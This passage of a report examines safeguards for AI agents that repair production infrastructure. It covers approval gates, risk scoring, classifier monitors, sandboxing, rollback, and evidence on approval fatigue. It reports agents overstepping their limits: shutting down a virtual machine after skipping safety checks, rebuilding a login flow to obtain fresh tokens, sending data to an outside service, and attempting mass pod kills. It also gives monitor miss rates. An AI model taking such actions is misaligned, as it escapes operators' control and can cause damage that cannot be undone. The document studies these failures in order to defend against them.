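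If an agent checks an object and then writes to it separately, somebody else can change the object in between. Kubernetes offers two ways to prevent this. One uses the version number that each object in a cluster has. If an update includes an old number, the server rejects it with a conflict error. This version check resembles Terraform's check on saved plans, and changes unrelated to the repair can also trigger it. The record of a crashing service changes whenever its count of healthy pods does, so during an outage the server might repeatedly reject a good repair.

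The other way is to test only the value that matters, in the same request that changes it:

```json
[
  {"op": "test",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/resources/limits/memory",
   "value": "512Mi"},
  {"op": "replace",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/resources/limits/memory",
   "value": "1Gi"}
]
```

The server makes the replacement only if the test succeeds. In the example above, the test would find 2 gigabytes, so the request would fail without changing anything.

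The test cannot show whether the repair is still needed. The limit might still be 512 megabytes after the rush has ended and the pods have stopped crashing, or the agent's diagnosis might have been wrong from the start. The agent should therefore also repeat the observation that justified the change, in this case by checking whether the operating system is still killing pods for lack of memory. The written plan in Stakpak's test began with a check like this, but an engineer had to run it. An agent that executes its own changes can repeat the check every time and show the engineer any unexpected result.

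### Is the approver still operating the system?

The main objection to approve-then-execute is that a person who approves every step is still operating the system. That person has to be awake, understand the fault and read each call, so the company has paid for automation and still needs the same on-call engineer. Approval also slows repairs. If a repair has three changes and each waits four minutes for approval, the waiting alone takes twelve minutes, longer than the ten-minute manual repair in Microsoft's example. People who get many requests may also begin to approve them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

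Defenders can reply that approving a change is a small part of the work. Before asking for approval, the agent has searched the logs, ruled out other causes, found the right resource and prepared a way to reverse the change. Afterwards, it will check whether the repair worked. An engineer who has been following the investigation may need only seconds to answer. The engineer may also know things the agent cannot learn from its tools, for example that a sale starts in an hour or that a colleague is testing the database.

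A better approval button can speed up the response when an engineer is already at the screen. When the engineer is asleep, most of the delay comes from waking up and understanding the problem, which the button doesn't shorten. A propose-only design needs the same engineer, who must then apply the change as well, so the delay is no reason to prefer that design. The delay counts most against requiring approval for every change, including a routine restart that engineers have approved each time the agent has proposed it.

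## The case for executing low-risk changes automatically

Supporters of automatic execution would let the agent make routine, low-risk changes immediately and require approval only for changes whose consequences justify the wait. Microsoft still considers human review appropriate for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but wants to make many more actions safe enough to run unattended.

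Microsoft gives the example of a service whose memory use reaches 94% at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds no recent deployment, recalls that a restart fixed a similar problem before, and recommends another. If the agent needs approval, the restart has to wait until someone wakes up. Otherwise, the agent restarts the service immediately and memory use falls to 42%. But memory use had been climbing for two hours and the problem had happened before, so the restart, though low-risk, may only have hidden a leak.

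The case for automatic execution depends on sorting changes correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by their potential damage and whether they can be undone. It first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends the rest to a person. An action on neither list therefore waits for a person instead of running automatically and risking an outage. Very broad categories block safe actions, and very narrow ones are hard to maintain.

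### Fixed tiers

Podala Narasimha proposes a grid with four kinds of action and three environments: development, staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) and production. The agent can read in all three without asking. It can also write proposals in all three, because a person reviews a production proposal before merging it. The agent can change a running system freely in development, but needs approval in production. The grid's entry for staging is "notify", which presumably means the agent makes the change and tells someone. Deletions need approval in development and staging, and the cluster rejects them in production.

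Such a grid is predictable, and a malicious log line cannot override it. But it automates no direct changes in production, where a night-time outage does the most damage. It also depends on correct labels. Podala Narasimha's sample policy identifies production by the prefix "prod-" in the name of a namespace, which is a named section of a cluster. The sample has no rule allowing restarts in other namespaces, so it blocks restarts in development that the grid permits. That error is harmless, but a team might correct it by allowing restarts in any namespace without the prefix. The agent could then restart a production service whose namespace lacked the prefix.

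### Settings for each trigger

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a separate run mode setting for each incident response plan and scheduled task, so a team can let the agent repair staging by itself but require approval before it acts on production incidents.

In March 2026, Microsoft documented Review as the default for incident plans, Autonomous as the default for scheduled tasks, and a global setting that capped both and defaulted to Review. By June, Microsoft had made Autonomous the default for incident plans too. The global setting still defaults to Review, but it now applies only to plans and tasks with no mode of their own.

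Part of the old cap still applies when someone creates a scheduled task through the API. According to Microsoft, a standard user creating a task this way cannot choose a mode above the global one, but an administrator can. Existing tasks keep their own mode, so switching the global setting to Review during an emergency would not stop a task already set to Autonomous.

A new agent has only read access until an administrator grants it more. In every mode, Microsoft blocks delete commands and commands to its store of passwords and keys, and the agent cannot modify resources an administrator has locked as read-only.

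Administrators can also write rules for individual tools, but an "ask" rule pauses the agent only in Review mode, according to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*. In Autonomous mode, the software approves the call automatically, so an "ask" rule for restarts adds no approval step if the trigger is left on Autonomous. In Review mode, any user can skip approval for a tool in one conversation by adding an "allow" rule, unless an administrator has denied that tool globally.

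These options are compatible with Microsoft's own rule that a person must approve every change in production, though they look much looser. The documentation describes what customers may choose, and Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. But the default for an incident plan is now looser than that rule, so customers who want to follow it need to select Review.

### Scoring the operation, target and evidence

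A trigger's run mode treats every change during an incident alike. Microsoft's own rule of requiring approval for every production change does too, and Microsoft regards this as a weakness. The same command may restart a disposable test machine or a database that ten services depend on. A restart is also easier to justify if the agent has confirmed that the machine is unresponsive than if it has only guessed.

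Microsoft is therefore building a guard, separate from the agent's own reasoning, that scores each proposed action on the operation, its target, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. The guard lets low-risk actions with current evidence proceed, and sends actions with critical targets or weak evidence to a person. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* still listed run modes and tool approval policies as the product's controls.

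Customers can build something similar with hooks, which are checks that run at set points in the agent's work. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes one that runs before each tool call and can allow it, deny it or ask a person. The check can be a script or a second language model. Only administrators can create hooks. A hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global rule against the tool, so a badly written one could permit an action that the rule would have blocked.

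### A shutdown after three of five checks

One of Microsoft's own failures shows why the evidence matters. Microsoft had told its agent to complete five safety checks before deallocating any virtual machine, which means shutting it down and releasing its hardware. On one occasion, the agent had finished three checks when the logging service stopped working. It matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and shut the machine down. The agent had permission to do this, and no attacker was involved. Microsoft does not say what the machine was running or whether the shutdown caused harm.

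Podala Narasimha's grid would have required approval for the shutdown in production but allowed it in development. An Autonomous trigger would have allowed it anywhere, and a team might trust a recurring clean-up with built-in checks to run alone. A guard that examined the evidence should have stopped the shutdown, because two results were missing. For a fixed procedure like this one, the guard can be ordinary code instead of a model, requiring five recent passing results before it releases the credential.

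But the agent made the change through a path that the approval policy didn't cover. Requiring approval for every change would not have stopped it, nor would a perfect guard on the usual path. Microsoft also reports closing a gap that allowed an action blocked in one tool to be performed through another channel. Whether changes run automatically or need human approval, every path to the system needs a gate.

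### Auto mode in Claude Code

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate model called a classifier already decides whether to allow or block actions that a person would otherwise have to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass re-examines only those. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decision, and a malicious log line cannot reach the classifier directly.

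This protection has a drawback for infrastructure work, where most of the evidence is tool output. In Microsoft's case, such a classifier might have detected that the agent had run too few checks, but it could not have determined whether they passed.

Anthropic published the first three results below with its account of the design, and the last two in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

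| Test | Auto mode's errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, one for each paid tester in a study | Allowed 11% |
| Synthetic attacks written with Apollo Research, a safety company | Allowed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

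The test on ordinary tool calls measured how often auto mode blocked harmless actions by mistake. The other four measured how often it allowed dangerous ones. The classifier missed some in each, though these tests differ too much to show a trend. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its early tests, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat an instruction to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the code's history. It could make the same mistake with an engineer's message to "get checkout working again".

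The human testers did far worse, blocking 13.6% of the same dangerous commands. They worked in a test environment with none of their own systems at risk, so engineers guarding a live database may be more careful. In a case closer to infrastructure work, Anthropic reports that during a long internal session Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

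Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous infrastructure scenarios.

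A guard may also do better if it can see what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, because each project defines "clean" differently. The paper's system runs each command in an isolated copy, has a separate model review the effects, and discards the changes if that model rejects them. With this system, 6.7% of 682 coding tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems, including auto mode. An infrastructure agent cannot test every action this way, because the system can undo only changes inside the copy, and a call to a cloud provider changes something outside it. A dry run is the nearest substitute, but it shows only which settings would change, not how the change would affect customers' traffic.

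### Remediation as a constrained decision

The guards above judge an action that the agent has already chosen. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, instead make the question of whether to act part of the choice. Their system can execute a repair, escalate to a person, wait for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing. It tries to

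maximise E[Σ *r*] subject to E[Σ *c*] ≤ *ε*

where E is the expected value and Σ adds up the decisions in an incident. (The full version gives later decisions slightly less weight.) The reward *r* is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and negative for a failure. The cost *c* counts false repairs, meaning executed actions that fail or make matters worse, and the operator chooses the limit *ε*.

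Before executing a repair, the system estimates the repair's blast radius, how hard it would be to reverse, and how uncertain its outcome is. The system rules out the repair if any estimate exceeds its own limit. A combined score could hide a serious problem. For instance, restarting a database and clearing a cache may each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart affects far more services and is much harder to undo.

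Dai and colleagues tested this on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking application with 41 services. They injected 11 kinds of fault and gave their system 12 possible repairs. The system learned from past decisions generated by a simulated operator.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Decisions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook (one standard repair for each fault) | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
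| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| One combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Separate risk limits, fixed threshold for escalation | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

In one incident, a network fault cut off the payment service. The runbook called for a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress. The full system scored that restart at 0.59 for irreversibility, just above the limit of 0.55, and drained the service's connections instead. The incident was over in 52 seconds.

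The full system made 39% fewer false repairs than the runbook, but it also acted less often. If the percentages refer to all decisions, as the formula suggests, the system executed 63.5% of them, and about 17.6% of its executed repairs were false, only slightly below the runbook's 18.3%. Most of the gain would then come from passing difficult cases to people, whose successes also count towards the incidents resolved. This supports having agents hand over difficult cases, but it does not show that the repairs they execute alone are safe. When Dai and colleagues adjusted several learning methods to escalate about 34% of decisions, their own method still had the fewest false repairs, at 11.4% against 13.8% for the next best.

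The rate of false repairs also exceeded the operator's limit, *ε*, reaching 11.2% when the limit was 10% and 7.8% when it was 5%. The system escalates less when the on-call engineers are busy. This saves their attention, but they are often busiest during a large outage, when a wrong change could do the most damage.

### Sorting the four checkout repairs

The table shows how three of these methods sort the four candidate fixes for the checkout failure, assuming the Azure agent has write permission. The last column is a judgement about what a good guard should do, because Microsoft has not published scores.

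| Fix | Podala Narasimha's grid | Azure trigger set to Autonomous | Guard that weighs operation, target and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | Approval | Runs | Hold: Kubernetes has already restarted it repeatedly without success |
| Raise the memory limit to 1 gigabyte | Approval | Runs | Run, if the machines have memory to spare |
| Roll back the release | Approval | Runs | Run only if the release did not change stored data; otherwise ask |
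| Delete and recreate the environment | Rejected | Blocked | Block |

Under the grid, the shop would have to wait for an engineer, while the Autonomous trigger would allow both a useless restart and the right repair. Only the guard distinguishes between them, which it can do because the evidence here is unusually good. The operating system recorded why it killed the pods, and the previous release ran with the higher limit.

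Raising the limit is therefore a strong candidate for automatic execution, with some conditions. The software should accept only a value that has worked before, because an agent that can choose any number could claim memory that other services need. It should also open a pull request with the same change, to prevent drift. Dai and colleagues' system could not yet handle this repair properly, because it selects from a fixed list of actions and cannot choose values such as a new memory limit.

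### Circuit breakers and rate limits

An agent allowed to restart a service without asking may do so repeatedly. Podala Narasimha describes one that keeps restarting a healthy program because the database it depends on has failed. Each restart looks low-risk by itself but makes the outage worse. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely kind of harm in practice because they require no attacker.

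A rate limit caps how many changes the agent can make in a given period. A circuit breaker stops the agent and hands the incident to a person when the repairs don't seem to be working. In Podala Narasimha's design, the breaker trips when repairs to the same object repeatedly fail, when the policy repeatedly blocks the agent's changes, or when a change does not improve the signal that triggered the alert. For the checkout service, a team might allow two changes an hour and stop the agent if failed orders have not fallen within five minutes of a change. These numbers are illustrative, and Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well such limits work.

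Claude Code has a breaker of this kind, which returns the user to manual approval after three consecutive blocks or 20 in one session. If the agent is running without a user to ask, Claude Code ends the process instead. An infrastructure agent handling an outage at night would also need to page an engineer, or nobody would be working on the outage after the process ended.

Both controls need to count changes across the whole system as well as for each object. An agent that restarts 50 services once each would stay within a limit of two restarts per service. The agent should also be unable to reset the count. Even then, these controls only limit repetition. Microsoft's agent shut down its virtual machine with a single action, which no reasonable rate limit would have stopped.

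## The case for limiting the agent's environment and keeping changes reversible

Supporters of the fourth position assume that some bad changes will get past approvals, risk scores and rate limits, because any agent that works for long enough will eventually do something harmful. They want to build the surrounding system so that the worst changes fail and engineers can undo the rest. Microsoft put the idea in the title of an August 2026 essay, "Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment."

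A control that runs alongside the agent is not much safer than a prompt, since the agent may be able to read, change or avoid it. Better models will make mistakes less often, but the damage from each mistake still depends on what the agent can reach.

### Moving the controls out of reach

One of the failures that led Microsoft to rebuild its agent happened during an early test, when the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired while it was creating a pull request. With no attacker involved, the agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login, and replaced the expired token with new ones, which it saved to disk for reuse.

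The control program, which enforces policy and fetches credentials, ran on the same machine as the credentials and the commands the model wrote. The control program could inspect a command before running it, but because they shared a machine, a command could also modify or kill the control program.

Microsoft now runs the control program in a trusted environment and the model's code and tools in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of an operating system). It rejected containers because they share the host machine's kernel. Inside the microVM, the agent can install packages, start programs and inspect files, but it can't access the files that hold the policy or the login code.

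The new boundary also blocks outgoing connections by default. In another test, an agent with no tool for reading images had sent a screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet. It could still try this in the new design, but the connection would fail.

Customers may not get this protection automatically. Microsoft's *Network Controls* lists "Unrestricted" as the product's default mode, which lets the agent reach any internet address. It recommends this mode only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. Customers can instead limit the agent to a list of permitted addresses or route its traffic through a private network, but traffic from the agent's connectors bypasses that network.

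### Credentials the agent can use but not hold

Tools inside the microVM still have to log in to GitHub, Azure and Kubernetes. If their credentials were stored in the microVM, any script or downloaded package running there could copy them. Blocking unfamiliar addresses would not fully solve this, because malicious code could post a stolen GitHub token to GitHub, which the agent has to be able to reach.

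Microsoft's solution gives each tool a placeholder instead of a credential. The tool sends its request with the placeholder, and a proxy outside the microVM checks it and substitutes a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If the agent is pushing a branch with the checkout fix, for example, it cannot use the placeholder to change the repository's settings or push to another repository.

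According to the essay, the real credential never enters the microVM. Microsoft's *Security overview* also describes the proxy, but in its design a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. Malicious code in the microVM might steal that token from the process, but could not steal one that the proxy adds later. Neither design hides a password that appears in a log or configuration file, so Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it.

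### Authority no wider than the caller's

When a whole team shares an agent, colleagues with fewer permissions can use it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it.

The platform applies this rule before the model starts work by choosing which tools to load, which memory to show and which credentials the proxy may supply. Readers can only watch the agent. Users can chat with it but can't change its shared behaviour, operators can manage shared settings, and only administrators can approve high-privilege actions.

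Shared memory needs the same protection. Suppose a user teaches the agent that scaling down the checkout service safely clears its alerts. If the agent recalls this in an administrator's session, the user has influenced an action they could not have ordered. The rule has to cover who can write to memory as well as who can give commands.

The rule is harder to apply when an alert, rather than a person, triggers the agent. An alert has no permissions of its own, so the agent has to use authority that an administrator granted in advance.

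The tools can also change after a team approves them. Microsoft found that an external tool server could quietly expand what it offered, and that the protocol connecting it to the agent had no way to detect this. Podala Narasimha suggests storing a hash of each tool's description and quarantining the server if the description changes. This check would not detect a server that changed a tool's behaviour but kept its description.

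An agent can stay within all of these limits and still make an unwise change. Microsoft's agent was authorized to shut down a virtual machine when it did so after three of five safety checks. Microsoft still requires approval for every production change.

Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services and resolved up to 50% without human intervention. If every production change needed approval, many of the incidents resolved this way presumably involved no change, perhaps because the alert was false or the fault had cleared, but Microsoft gives no breakdown.

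### An admission policy for agents

Kubernetes roles can permit scaling but cannot forbid scaling to zero, so Podala Narasimha adds a validating admission policy, a set of short rules for the admission-control stage. A simplified version looks like this:

```yaml
failurePolicy: Fail
matchConstraints:
  resourceRules:
  - resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale"]
    operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
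    apiGroups: ["apps"]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
matchConditions:
- name: sent-by-an-agent
  expression: "request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')"
validations:
- message: "Agents cannot delete a service."
  expression: "request.operation != 'DELETE'"
- message: "Agents cannot scale a service to zero."
  expression: "request.operation == 'DELETE' || !has(object.spec.replicas) || object.spec.replicas > 0"
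```

The first block selects requests that change or delete a deployment, the Kubernetes object that manages a group of identical pods, such as those running the checkout service. The match condition limits the policy to accounts in a namespace called "agents". The first rule rejects deletions, and the second rejects any request that sets the number of pods ("replicas") to zero. If the server cannot evaluate a rule, "failurePolicy: Fail" makes it reject the request.

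Suppose a malicious log line causes the agent to try to scale the checkout service to zero. The server rejects the call, even if the agent or a thief bypasses the agent's software and uses the agent's token directly. An engineer can still make the same change, because engineers' accounts are outside the "agents" namespace. The agent can still raise the memory limit.

However, the policy identifies an agent only by its account. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, the agent's calls go through tool servers that have their own accounts, so the match condition has to include those accounts too. If the agent uses an administrator's identity, Kubernetes treats its requests as the administrator's and does not apply the policy.

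The policy also covers only the objects it lists. An agent with permission to delete a whole namespace could still remove the checkout service, because Kubernetes would delete the namespace's contents under its own account. The agent's role therefore has to exclude permission to delete namespaces or stored data.

The rule against scaling to zero also needs testing, because it accepts requests with no replica count, and Kubernetes can omit the count when it is zero. Even when the rule works, it would let an agent cut the service from 20 pods to one during the evening rush. A stricter rule could compare the new count with the old one, which Kubernetes makes available to the policy, but someone has to anticipate that case.

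### Rehearsing a repair in a replica

Fixed rules cannot predict how restarting one service will affect the ten that depend on it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that tries each repair in a replica first. A language model reads the diagnosis and ranks possible repairs of five types: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting request rates, and rolling back a configuration.

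The replica consists of simple stand-ins for the real services, connected in the same way. It replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair, and simulates the next 60 seconds. GuardedAct then calculates the blast radius of repair *a*:

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) · *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the target. The weight *w* is the service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the fraction of simulated time it spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before, or if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

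The second score, rollback confidence, combines the blast radius with how easily engineers can reverse that type of repair:

*RC*(*a*) = 1 − (*B*(*a*) / *B*<sub>max</sub>) · (1 − *r*(*a*))

*B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the candidates for the incident. Reversibility, *r*, ranges from 0.90 for a configuration rollback to 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct runs the repair if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. A restart with 40% of the largest blast radius scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, so it runs. A restart with the largest blast radius scores 0.10, so GuardedAct asks a person.

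Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a demonstration social network with 30 pods, and ran 100 trials of each.

| Method | Trials recovered | Healthy services harmed | Mean recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Model limited to the five repair types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
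| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35.0% |

More than half of GuardedAct's reduction in harm came from limiting the model to five types of repair, before any replica or score was in use. This fits the survey by Zhao and colleagues, whose strongest example of automated repair is Narya, a system that predates language-model agents and has a 15-month record in production. They attribute the strength of that evidence to Narya's narrow set of actions and safety conditions. The rest of GuardedAct's improvement is harder to attribute, because people also reviewed about a third of its actions.

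The formula also has two weaknesses. A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, so GuardedAct would run one even if the replica predicted that it would take down every service. When there is only one candidate repair, its blast radius is automatically the largest, so any repair other than a configuration rollback goes to a person even if the predicted harm is tiny. Comparing each repair with a fixed limit on acceptable damage would avoid both problems.

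A replica can also differ from production in important ways. Stand-ins that replay old measurements do not run the checkout program, so they might not reproduce its need for 700 megabytes of memory. They may also lack a dependency that nobody recorded, and a slow leak would not show up in 60 simulated seconds. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a repair aimed at the wrong service can look safe in the replica and run automatically.

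Some designs test changes in a closer copy of the real system. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a system that executes recovery actions in a replica of the affected machines and services. This can show both whether a repair works and what it might break. But a closer copy takes more effort to keep up to date, and it still lacks real customers, whose traffic may be causing the fault.

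### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

An agent can make a repair, measure the result and undo the repair if the system gets worse, instead of predicting the effect beforehand. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with four agents. Two detect and diagnose faults with read-only access, one makes repairs, and one undoes them.

Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS records the state of the system, runs the commands, and then compares severity before and after. Severity is

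*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and each *w* a weight. STRATUS keeps the repair only if severity is no higher than before. Otherwise it works back through a list of its changes, newest first, and restores each object's earlier state. In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, an upgrade with a faulty program raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

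This works only if every action can be undone. STRATUS therefore rejects irreversible actions or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in a test suite called AIOpsLab, while the next-best agent solved six. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of STRATUS to see which mattered.

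| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid the failed attempt. The exact rates are uncertain with only 13 problems, but a rise from three to nine is large. A stronger model would probably get more repairs right the first time and depend less on the undo.

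STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in a second suite, ITBench, but this result is weaker evidence because in eight ITBench problems it took advantage of injected faults that disappeared when the pods restarted. Restarting would not repair a fault such as a wrong memory limit.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never rises above its starting level in any state that other agents can see, but this guarantee does not extend to customers. During the faulty upgrade, severity doubled before the undo, and shoppers would have been affected. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems, so on a live shop customers would be exposed to many failed attempts.

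An undo also has to start in time. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a controller that takes a snapshot before a change, watches service levels for the next few seconds, and reverts the change if they fall. That check would miss a repair that exhausts a database's connections an hour later.

### When several agents share a system

STRATUS uses a lock to let only one of its agents make changes at a time, but the lock doesn't stop engineers or other companies' agents from making changes. If an engineer changes the checkout configuration while STRATUS is repairing it, restoring the earlier state could erase the engineer's work. A safe undo therefore depends on coordinating every person and agent that can change the system.

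Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a layer between agents and the cloud, for this purpose. It keeps a shared record of resources, their dependencies and their capacity limits. Before forwarding a request, CloudWeaver locks the resources it would affect and reserves any capacity the request needs. If the request conflicts with another agent's work, CloudWeaver reports which resource is in conflict and what the other agent is trying to do. In their example, two agents delete the same virtual machine. CloudWeaver would tell the first agent that the second was building a replacement, so the first would not keep retrying until it destroyed the replacement.

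Locking everything would be simpler but slower. In a trial with six Azure operations from three sessions, running them one at a time took 33.03 seconds. Running them in parallel took 18.33 seconds, but Azure rejected one because it conflicted with another. CloudWeaver completed all six in 25.55 seconds. The method worked in this single run, but the trial didn't test how it would perform with hundreds of agents.

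CloudWeaver's locks prevent collisions, but a team may also want to decide whose change takes priority. In *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026), agents propose an outcome instead of calling the cloud directly. Software checks each proposal against the live system, ranks competing proposals by the sender's authority and a score for past reliability, and refers ties to a person. One sample rule blocks an agent with a low reliability score from overriding a change a human made in the past hour.

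If OpenKedge accepts a proposal, it issues temporary credentials for one action on one resource, much as AWS does after an operator's approval. In a simulation, OpenKedge stopped an agent from deleting a machine that the agent believed was unused, because AWS's records showed that other systems depended on it. If the records had not listed those dependencies, the deletion could have gone ahead even with such narrow credentials. He and Yu report individual scenarios like this one but do not give an error rate.

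### Effects that nobody can undo

*Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that people can reverse, actions they can only compensate for, and actions they can do nothing about. If an agent mistakenly emails a shop's customers that their payments failed, the shop can send a correction, but the customers have already read the first message and some may have paid twice. An "undo" button for such an action gives the operator false confidence.

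Even when a backup of deleted data exists, restoring it can destroy newer data. If a shop restores its orders database at 8 p.m. from a 6 p.m. snapshot, it loses two hours of orders unless it has recorded them separately. Leaks are worse, because a customer list can't be made secret again once strangers have seen it. Engineers can replace a leaked password, but they can't reverse what someone has already done with it.

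Rollback is also rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that can revert only their own memory or an unfinished task, so even fewer can reverse an effect on the outside world.

Most supporters of this position therefore keep human approval for irreversible changes. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action, but recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems, where a snapshot may not help. Microsoft likewise wants to reserve human review for consequences that the system cannot limit by itself. Engineers can let the agent try reversible changes because they can undo its mistakes, but they can prevent an irreversible loss only before the call runs.

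The line between the two categories therefore matters, and designers draw it differently. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may take only reversible actions on its own, and it classes cutting off a user's live session as reversible. Cai and colleagues give a restart a reversibility of only 0.10. Both actions can interrupt a customer in the middle of a payment. The customer can log in again, but the payment may be lost.

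## How well human reviewers catch bad changes

Propose-only and approve-then-execute designs depend on a person noticing when the agent's change is wrong. Designs that run low-risk changes automatically also depend on this for the riskier changes they send to a person. Developers surveyed for *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted people to keep this reviewing role in production, but a gate helps only if the reviewer rejects bad changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate.

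Most of the measurements come from coding agents and simulated office work, not from engineers repairing servers during an outage.

### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so even someone who read every one closely might approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more closely than single commands, or they may reject plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they spot a danger.

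Planting a clearly dangerous command among permission prompts tests whether reviewers are careful, which an approval rate alone cannot show. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt in each coding session with such a command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, although testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the study to support making automated review the default, but even 17% is very low for commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

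Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This approach suits code, which a developer can inspect and revert before anyone uses it, better than infrastructure, where one API call can delete a database before anyone has reviewed the call.

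In August, Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose different modes may do different work, so these figures don't cleanly compare the two kinds of review.

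### Reports of agents damaging files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most describe lost, corrupted or leaked data, while 83 describe a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable.

Gaps in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action (six reports fall into both groups). One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Another showed a long chain of shell commands whose only purpose was to replace one word in a file. Even an attentive reviewer could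 approve a harmful command when shown prompts like these.

These counts cannot show how often review fails, because people rarely file a report when they reject a bad command. The software around the agent contributed to 218 reports and the model to 168, so review was not the most common cause. Some reports again fall into more than one category.

### Fewer requests and rules written in advance

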